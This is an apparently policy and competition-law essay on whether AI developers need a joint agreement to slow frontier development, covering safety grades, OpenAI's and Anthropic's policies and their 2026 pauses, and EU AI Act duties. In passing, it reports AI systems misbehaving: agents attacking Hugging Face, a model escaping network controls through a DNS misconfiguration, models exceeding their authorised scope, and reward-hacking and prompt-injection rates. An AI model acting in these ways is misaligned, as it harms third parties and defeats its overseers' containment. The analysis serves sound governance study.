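| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
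| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four received a lower grade than in the winter, three received the same grade and one received a higher grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the results as a sign that the industry's voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), which reported on the winter edition, had already described companies as so busy racing that they lacked a robust strategy for controlling superintelligent systems.

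The grades do not show that the race caused the decline. All nine companies face competition, so there is no protected company to compare them with. The three that most often lead the race also have the best grades, although one would expect the opposite if the fiercest competitors always cut safety work the most. Perhaps only the leaders have room to be cautious, as in some of the race models, but Meta's grade rose while it was pursuing them. Wealth, the beliefs of the people in charge and national regulation could explain the ranking just as well.

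The reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. A company that doubts the danger has little reason to guard against it, with or without rivals. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, were among 16 companies that promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, by the Paris summit in February 2025. Sixteen months after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that both publish a full framework. It attributed Z.ai's inaction to deference to the government, which an agreement between competitors would not address either.

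The institute is not neutral either, since it organised the best-known call for a pause in 2023. Stuart Russell, one of its reviewers, accuses companies of planning to release systems even when they are demonstrably unsafe to release. His judgement deserves attention, but the reviewers mostly graded what companies disclose and did not watch them decide how long to test.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises that the American government had obtained from them in 2023 and 2024, using only what the companies had made public. The average was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, although the accounts of shortened testing there date from the same period. A developer can evidently be good at publishing policies and still rush a particular launch, so these scores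 don't show whether a company cut safety work to launch sooner.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero. Competition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a developer whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable asset, possibly to a rival, and so has a strong commercial reason to guard them. Some companies may have scored zero because they keep their security measures secret, rather than because they lack them.

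### What insiders say

Some evidence comes from former employees, who saw the companies from the inside. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning very capable systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Another safety researcher, who left OpenAI some months later, warned that even a responsible developer faces rivals who can "cut corners to catch up", and that this pushes everybody to speed up.

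Only the second of these statements is about competition. A company with no rivals might also neglect safety for a shiny product, because it would still want the revenue sooner. The second researcher described the race as a general mechanism and did not name a test that OpenAI had dropped because of it. In its charter, which Felstead also quotes, OpenAI said it was concerned that development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". This prediction shows that the company foresaw the problem, and an authority might ask what it had done on its own to avoid it.

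More than 1,100 employees had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it appeared in July 2026. They described pressure against any one company slowing down alone. This is better evidence than one disgruntled employee's resignation because many people at competing companies gave the same account of their own industry.

It is still evidence from interested witnesses. Employees who own shares in a leading developer would gain if an agreement froze its lead. But they would lose if slower progress reduced the value of their shares, which makes their support for pacing more credible. The signatories also chose themselves, so the letter doesn't show the views of colleagues who disagreed or were afraid to sign. Above all, a thousand signatures on a shared text show that the fear is common, but they are not testimony about a particular event. An authority would learn more from one email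 explaining why a four-week test was cut to one week.

Critics attribute worse motives to the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view within the American government, that the companies want protection from newcomers. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed for stock-market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Executives in that position have reasons both to reassure investors about safety and to keep releasing products. OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027, a decision Altman linked to growing safety concerns. This at least suggests that companies can delay commercial plans over safety.

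Clubic reports a less sinister explanation from Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division. He thinks the developers want an exemption because none of them wants to hold back alone while its rivals advance at full speed. The developers may well be sincere, but companies that wanted less competition would give the same reason.

### The case that competition makes AI safer

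Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects the idea that competition discourages safety work. According to Clubic, he argues that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour themselves, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product and a developer that offers one will fall behind. He compares AI to cars, saying that holding back a faster car until it is safe does not mean giving up on building better cars. On this view, stopping to fix a model helps a developer compete.

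Parts of the market do work like this. A company that asks an agent to repair its software loses out if the agent manipulates the test meant to check the repair, which engineers call reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, a safety start-up, measured this in a tracker covering 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places even though the two companies compete fiercely, so intense rivalry can coexist with good results on a fault that annoys customers.

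The same figures are also evidence against Zuckerberg's argument. If customers punished every such fault, a model that cheats in half the scenarios should be impossible to sell. Customers may not have known about the cheating, since most public data on safety came from the developers' own tests until the tracker appeared. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that publishing comparisons will start a "race to the top". He has a commercial interest in demand for safety testing, but his reasoning is sound, because customers can reward developers for safer models only if they can tell which models are safer.

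Customers also cannot pick a safe developer and stay with it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system reads. Attackers got through 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3 per cent for an open model from Nvidia. But a different Google model ranked near the bottom of another table.

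Liability, like demand, gives developers a reason to invest in safety. In October 2026 eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). They followed the model of an earlier case against Meta. A developer that expects such suits has a reason to spend money on protecting young users even if its rivals do not. Felstead, who believes that a race to the bottom is a real danger, concedes that the market or the fear of costly regulatory action may create some profit motive for safety.

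Concern for reputation can make a developer more cautious even when the harmed party is not a customer. Hugging Face was a bystander, yet OpenAI paused some of its training and slowed its wider development after the attack. The public embarrassment evidently made delay worthwhile. However, developers cannot wait for an accident to prompt such caution if the first one might be a catastrophe.

In September 2026 a Law360 headline credited Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's executive vice-president in charge of competition, with the view that competition mitigates AI risk, but her reported words do not go that far. The article (Perlman, 2026) opens with her concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. In the speech, given in New York on 17 September and published by the European Commission, she described antitrust enforcement as the first line of defence in keeping markets "open and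 contestable". If she did believe that rivalry makes AI developers more careful, they would have trouble persuading her services of the opposite.

Three days earlier she had set out her position more fully in Madrid. Infobae's *Ribera defiende una regulación europea de la IA* (2026) reports that she wants safe, transparent AI governance that builds on competitive markets, prevents the concentration of power and holds developers responsible. She also warned against AI that grows on synthetic data and algorithms nobody controls. She expects competition mainly to reduce the risk that a few companies control the technology. That risk is serious, and a pace cap agreed between incumbents could make it worse. But her argument does not refute the developers' claim, because ten companies could hold equal shares of the market and all test too little.

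### Who notices the risk

Most of the disagreement can be resolved by separating the risks customers will pay to avoid from the risks to outsiders. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A customer with no interest in chemical or biological weapons could use the model for years without discovering this weakness.

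The Future of Life Institute's grades loosely fit this division. Seven of the nine companies did better on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two failed both. But current harms include some that fall on outsiders, such as those from military use, and companies may score badly on existential safety simply because nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers. Zuckerberg's argument should also work best for current harms, yet Meta's D− there is lower than the grades of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

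Competition can also lead companies to protect people other than their customers. In the *Car Emissions* case, which Clubic mentions, carmakers paid about a billion dollars in fines because they had agreed not to clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The agreement would have been pointless unless at least one of them might otherwise have done better, so they evidently expected to compete over cleaner exhaust, even though it mostly benefits people outside the car. AI developers might likewise compete over protection against biological misuse if governments, insurers or large customers began to ask for it.

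Comparing how developers test for the two kinds of risk could also help prove that competition has cut safety work. If a developer shortened its tests for biological misuse from four weeks to one after a rival announced a launch, but left its reliability tests untouched, laziness or a general staff shortage would not easily explain the difference. The accounts of GPT-4o come nearest to this pattern, because the hurried tests were for catastrophic risks and the deadline reportedly depended on Google. It is unclear from these accounts whether OpenAI also shortened its other tests, but its internal release schedules would show this.

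## Have developers kept safety limits without an agreement?

Competition may have shortened some tests, but developers do not need an agreement if their individual policies would protect the public about as well. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how far their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In the second half of 2026, without a contract, OpenAI twice stopped training and withheld a model, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. So far, their restraint has looked less dependent on rivals than their policies suggest.

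### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, so OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. However, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

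Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line when it appeared, but OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for misuse than for accidents. Suppose a rival's model will help anyone build a biological weapon. If OpenAI stopped refusing the same requests, the extra danger might be small, because attackers could already use the other model. With accidents, however, each developer adds to the risk. If two developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of their agents, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent, so a rival's poor containment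 would not excuse OpenAI's.

An authority could treat the clause as a sign that OpenAI's restraint depends on its rivals, but the clause does not prove that OpenAI has lowered any standard. Evidence that OpenAI had used the clause would be much better, and it would be public because OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI considers the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, unsuited to its current systems, so the clause may also disappear.

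In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework will continue to guide it where its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. This helps OpenAI's reputation but weakens any claim that it would do more than the law requires only if its rivals signed an agreement.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the company accepted that it would have to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures.

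Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), Anthropic writes that its earlier commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, although the danger to society depends on all of them. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates the measures it expects to take whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

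This is nearly the legal argument for indispensability. Anthropic dropped the pledge more than six months before Amodei called for coordination, so it was probably not building a case for competition authorities. But in the same passage, Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because of a prediction, which it would have to support with evidence under Article 101(3).

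The argument also assumes that a developer loses most of its influence once it falls behind. But Amodei writes in a footnote to his November essay that a responsible company still influences others by its example when it is not in the lead, though less powerfully. A developer that fell six months behind might therefore still do useful research and shame its rivals into copying it.

Outsiders judged the change more harshly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi thought that blaming competitive pressure for it left a lot out but did not seem wrong. He wrote that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider developers' safety promises worthless. Anthropic gave up its pledge 11 months after publishing the 2025 version. A promise that a developer can rewrite when it becomes burdensome gives the public less certainty than a statute would.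 It is less clear that a contract between developers would be better than such a promise, because if all of them found it burdensome, they could agree to change it, and the public could not sue to stop them.

### What Anthropic now promises if others act

In an appendix, Anthropic makes three commitments that work in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause. They raise Anthropic's safeguards when competitors are careful or far behind.

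| Developer | Situation | Response | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It "may adjust" its own requirements | No |
| Anthropic | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | It requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
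| Anthropic | All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | It matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can match them |
| Anthropic | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, where a first-mover disadvantage would be greatest. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. An agreement could fill this gap if the careless rival signed it, but a rival willing to sign might not be careless.

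The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic considers models highly capable when they could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because research has been automated.

Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations exists. A company cannot match its rivals' safeguards if it doesn't know what they are. Reliable information would make these commitments more useful even without a duty to pause, much as it does in the assurance game. Competition law allows firms to react independently to their rivals' conduct, so a company could achieve some coordination without a contract by publicly promising to be careful if others are. An authority might still object if companies began using such announcements to negotiate with one another.

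### The safeguards Anthropic expects to provide alone

The most useful part of the policy for an authority may be a table that compares Anthropic's own plans with its recommendations for the industry on four kinds of danger.

Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard by itself for models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It expects the same for misaligned models that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work. It doesn't guarantee this in either case, because attackers adapt and models may learn to manipulate tests. But by its own account, it can take these precautions without an agreement with its rivals.

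Anthropic promises less than it recommends for the industry on models that could replace rare experts in developing new biological weapons. It will extend its existing protections to more of the likely threats. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, at about the fourth level of a scale devised by the think tank RAND. The gap is similar for models that automate AI research. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of its own development work, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI that advanced on its own.

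An agreement would therefore be easier to justify for the second pair of dangers than for the first. Even for the second pair, competition may not be the main obstacle. Anthropic calls some of the security work "moonshot" research, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it. If so, an agreement would not provide that knowledge, though it might give developers time to look for it.

The policy could also produce better evidence later. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it considers the risk from the industry's systems high but goes ahead partly because its own model adds little to that risk, Anthropic must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If this reasoning plays a major role, Anthropic's board and an independent trust that helps govern the company must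 both approve the report. Such a report, written before any dispute, could show that a rival's conduct had persuaded Anthropic to accept a risk it would otherwise have refused.

### What the developers did in 2026

The conduct of both companies in 2026 is more encouraging than their policies. The first pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

| Limit | Trigger | Scope | Length |
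|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and signs that the Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks | Part of the training for models due for release, and the largest planned training run | About two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training got past network controls on 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days |
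| OpenAI, autumn | GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet the company's safety standards in time | Release of one model | No release in October as planned |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pre-training of the next frontier model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the two reasons for the August pause. The company stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. It released Astra that month with stronger safeguards.

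The August pause worked much like the conditional pause, one of the four model agreements, except that OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when the safeguards were good enough. An agreement would have added an outside judge. Outsiders had reason to want one, because OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

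The September pause was shorter but broader. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, a research model gained limited access to the internet by exploiting a misconfiguration in the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The incident was the second containment failure in about ten weeks, but the company stopped before anyone outside it had reported comparable damage.

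OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and concedes that its new requirements slow releases. But OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November. If these replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited only about a month longer for an improvement.

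Anthropic's delay is the hardest to explain as a reaction to an accident. Amodei said that no security or safety incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted it (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment before pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The delay did not affect the models already on sale, so customers lost nothing immediately (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

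Better protection of model weights is among the goals that Anthropic's policy guarantees least. The company nevertheless delayed its next model, partly to improve that protection, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. Published promises seem to be a poor guide to what a developer will do, since it may do less or more than it promised.

### Whether rivals followed

None of these limits depended on a rival taking a matching step, but both companies clearly wanted one to. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had used a staff meeting to discuss a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui added that agreement with them might be difficult. OpenAI paused on its own later that month, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October.

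Rivals copied measures that did not stop them from training. In November OpenAI began admitting outside assessors, two months after Anthropic committed to doing so. When Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would do the same. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI published its own proposal for shared safety standards.

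The first-mover argument would predict this difference. Admitting assessors costs some money and means giving up some secrecy, whereas halting training loses time, which benefits a rival that keeps working. But the rivals may also have had no reason to stop. A flaw in OpenAI's network did not mean that Google's had the same one, and if Google's system was sound, shutting it down would have wasted two weeks. An authority would need to know whether a rival had a comparable problem before treating the rival's continued work as evidence of a race.

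### What the limits cost

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it has to make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to act on its principles. Both statements are plausible, but both companies are asking for common rules, and the case for such rules is stronger if acting alone puts a company at a large commercial disadvantage.

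Comparing each company's revenue, users and place in the model rankings before and after a pause would not show the effect of the pause, as the autumn of 2026 illustrates. By 11 September, soon after the August pause, so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its USD 200 ChatGPT Pro service because it lacked computing capacity. Customers had evidently not deserted the company, but Astra's popularity reflects work done mostly before the pause. A count of new Pro subscribers for those days would also measure the shortage of capacity rather than the effect of the pause.

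The effect of lost training time may also appear only when the next model comes out late or proves weaker than it would have been. By then the company will have changed its prices, hired people and released other products. Rankings can also miss this effect at first, because they compare models that people can already use. A developer could lose two months on an unreleased model while its older one stayed at the top.

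Comparing the company with a rival that did not pause would overstate the cost of the pause. Suppose two developers would each have earned 110 in a month without a pause. One pauses, and customers worth 5 move to the other, so they earn 105 and 115. The gap of 10 is twice the actual loss, because it also includes the rival's gain. Anthropic's share price would be no more reliable, because the company had been listed only since November and announced the delay in an essay that also proposed new legislation.

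Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power a task needs. If so, the same machines can do about 17 per cent less work (100 divided by 120 is 83 per cent). OpenAI has made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its strongest models and, since 7 August, has also applied it whenever Astra uses tools. A rival without such monitoring could use that capacity to train models or serve customers. OpenAI accepted this first-mover disadvantage without waiting for anyone else, even while it was short of capacity.

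Mathur reports that Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies, and where Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead but little more than a tenth of a one-year lead. So the delay may be risky against OpenAI even if it seems acceptable against Chinese developers. These fractions assume that a late start delays the finished model by the same amount, which better security or faster training might prevent.

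### Two readings of the same record

An authority that doubted the need for an agreement could rely heavily on this record. Within four months, two close competitors imposed four limits on themselves, addressing different kinds of danger at different stages, from the start of training to release. OpenAI withheld a model it could have sold, and Anthropic delayed one although nothing had gone wrong. The authority could conclude, as the Dutch authority did with the supermarkets, that firms claiming to need an agreement had shown by their conduct that they did not.

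The comparison with the supermarkets is imperfect, though, because they replaced almost all their regular chicken and did not bring it back, whereas OpenAI resumed training within weeks. Its two pauses, which covered different work, add up to about 25 days, or about 7 per cent of a year. Amodei hopes to gain one or two years for research. He is asking for slower progress rather than a complete halt, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but nothing either company did alone in 2026 came close to that amount of time.

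Developers have so far stopped alone only briefly, which supporters of an agreement could cite as evidence that one is needed. They have not always stopped in response to an incident, since Anthropic's delay followed none and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of its own tests. Even so, Anthropic acted in the year of the Hugging Face attack and the employees' open letter, and its caution may not last through a few years without such events.

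The brief pauses are also ambiguous. A company may resume after 11 days because it has repaired the fault, in which case a longer pause would have delayed its models without any benefit. Or it may resume because competitive pressure keeps it from waiting longer. An agreement would help only in the second case. OpenAI's remark about the competitive disadvantage of pausing suggests the second, but OpenAI paused despite that disadvantage, so the remark does not show that competition shortened the pause.

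How much this record matters depends on which clause developers want to defend. They would struggle to call a binding duty to monitor agents or repair containment indispensable for OpenAI, which has adopted both. A common test standard would be easier to defend if it bound developers that had not taken such steps, or stopped the others from abandoning them. There is no precedent either way for a conditional pause lasting many months, and nothing in the record supports a pace cap that applies even when a developer has found no fault in its model.

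An authority could test the two explanations for the brief pauses by asking OpenAI for its documents from those 11 days in September. If its safety staff had declared the repair complete before training resumed, competition would not explain the short pause. If they had asked for another month and managers had refused because Google was about to release a model, the company would have much of the evidence it needs.

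## Does the AI Act already require what an agreement would add?

The AI Act may already have required some of the restraint that OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026. Developers may still need an agreement for restraint that the Act does not require, but lawyers disagree about what it requires.

### When the law already demands the same thing

Under the European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, firms do not need an agreement to comply with a specific obligation under EU or national law, because the legislator has decided that each must comply individually. A developer therefore could not defend a contract by saying that its rivals would otherwise break the law, though it could report them to the regulator.

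The Commission allows two exceptions. One applies if regulation leaves part of a market failure unaddressed and, for instance, firms agree on a standard substantially higher than the legal minimum. The other applies if firms can reach the legislator's goal faster or more cheaply together, provided the regulation leaves room for an agreement and the firms still meet all the regulation's requirements.

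Suppose a law required each developer to spend two weeks testing whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. An agreement to test for the same two weeks would add nothing, but eight weeks might count as a substantially higher standard. The Commission does not define "substantially". The developers might also save money by preparing the tests together, but they could not have one developer test its model on behalf of all, because the law would require each to test its own.

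The Commission wrote this rule for laws with a sustainability objective, and developers might object that AI safety is not a sustainability objective. The objection would help them little, because under the general indispensability test an authority asks what each firm would do without the agreement, and it would normally assume that each firm obeys the law.

### The duties in the Act

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations), but the developer can try to rebut this. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported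 in April that the threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would soon exceed it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A low threshold brings more developers under the strictest duties, which leaves less for an agreement to add.

Article 55 imposes four duties on the developers of these models:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
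- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise from the model's development.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks.

The Act does not specify how long the tests must last or how much risk may remain. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act leaves key decisions about systemic risk to the companies themselves. The Guidelines deny indispensability where the law imposes "specific obligations", so developers could argue that a duty to reduce risk is too vague to count and that they need an agreement to make it precise. An authority could reply that a code of practice already provides much of that precision.

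### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 56 provides for codes of practice that turn the Act's duties into working methods. Independent experts wrote the current Code, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act and does not replace it (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk. A developer that does not sign must still obey Article 55 but has to prove its compliance another way.

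Three commitments in the Safety and Security chapter overlap with the proposals for an agreement. First, each signatory sets in advance how much risk it will accept, and commits to stop developing, selling or using a model that exceeds this level until it has reduced the risk. This amounts to a conditional pause that each company imposes on itself. A joint pause would differ mainly in who sets the threshold. Suppose three developers would pause once a model succeeds in 40, 60 and 80 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, respectively. A joint threshold of 50 per cent would make the second and third pause earlier, while the first could still pause at 40. A joint threshold of 80 per cent would add nothing, because all three would already pause at or before that point.

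Signatories also have to let independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself. The Act is less definite, because Article 55 requires evaluation and a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) mentions internal or independent external testing. Signatories have promised outside testing either way, so an agreement to call in outside evaluators before a release would add little. Amodei's embedded evaluators would add a good deal, because they would have continuing access.

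Finally, the Code requires signatories to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and of an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two. The reports go to the authorities, who must respect their confidentiality, so a rival with the same weakness may never learn of it. Under the sample clause for an information exchange, rivals would get a report too. The clause would also cover near misses, such as a model that leaves its assigned environment but harms nobody, which generally fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident.

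A signatory's promises under a voluntary code belong in the counterfactual even if they are not legal duties, because it made them without any contract with its rivals. Developers could object more strongly to counting such promises for a non-signatory like Meta, which has only the general wording of Article 55 to follow.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Models that were on the market before the duties took effect have a transition period. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

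The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is EUR 15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of EUR 40 billion would risk a fine of up to EUR 1.2 billion for inadequate safeguards but up to EUR 4 billion for a prohibited agreement with its rivals, so its lawyers might well worry more about the agreement.

In late August the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers it did not name about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. Some news reports have combined the two, giving the impression that the Commission asked all 30 about safety. Andreas Mätzler, a law firm partner, adds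 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of that month's requests. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. When Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported on the October requests, the Commission had not established a breach or imposed a penalty.

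The Guidelines' rule depends on what the law requires, although developers could argue that a duty nobody has yet enforced will not restrain their rivals. The regulator is new and has sent two rounds of questions within three months, so it is not obviously ineffective. A contract would not necessarily work better, because a company that does not know what its agents are doing cannot report it to its rivals or to the regulator.

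According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that competition was fierce and that companies under pressure might market products they had not tested enough. Developers could quote this as official support for part of their reasoning. But she also said that a company should not market a system of its own that it considers very dangerous, a decision each company can make alone.

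### Models that stay inside the company

An agreement seems most likely to add something for models that a developer has not released. Huijts thinks that the Act generally does not cover such models, and its wording gives considerable support to this view. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. A company that uses its own AI system may be "putting it into service", which brings the system within the Act, but for models the clause on scope mentions only placing them on the market.

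Other passages suggest that the duties can apply before a model is released. Under Recital 97, some models that companies use purely for internal processes are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. Recital 110 refers to risks throughout a model's life cycle and mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, which could happen before release. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that the Commission considers the life cycle to begin with the large pre-training run.

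*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) presents both sides and leaves the question open. It points out that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. This matters for recursive self-improvement, because a developer could use a model to build its successor for months before any customer saw either. Article 2(6) separately excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. A model that speeds up the development of commercial products may not fit that description, even if only researchers use it.

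Huijts has the better argument about a model that its developer never intends to release. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but the Court of Justice does not allow them to override the law's operative provisions, and the provisions on scope refer to the market. The argument is weaker for a model that the developer does release. On a reading that reconciles most of these passages, the duties then reach back to the beginning of training, so the developer cannot wait until release to assess risks.

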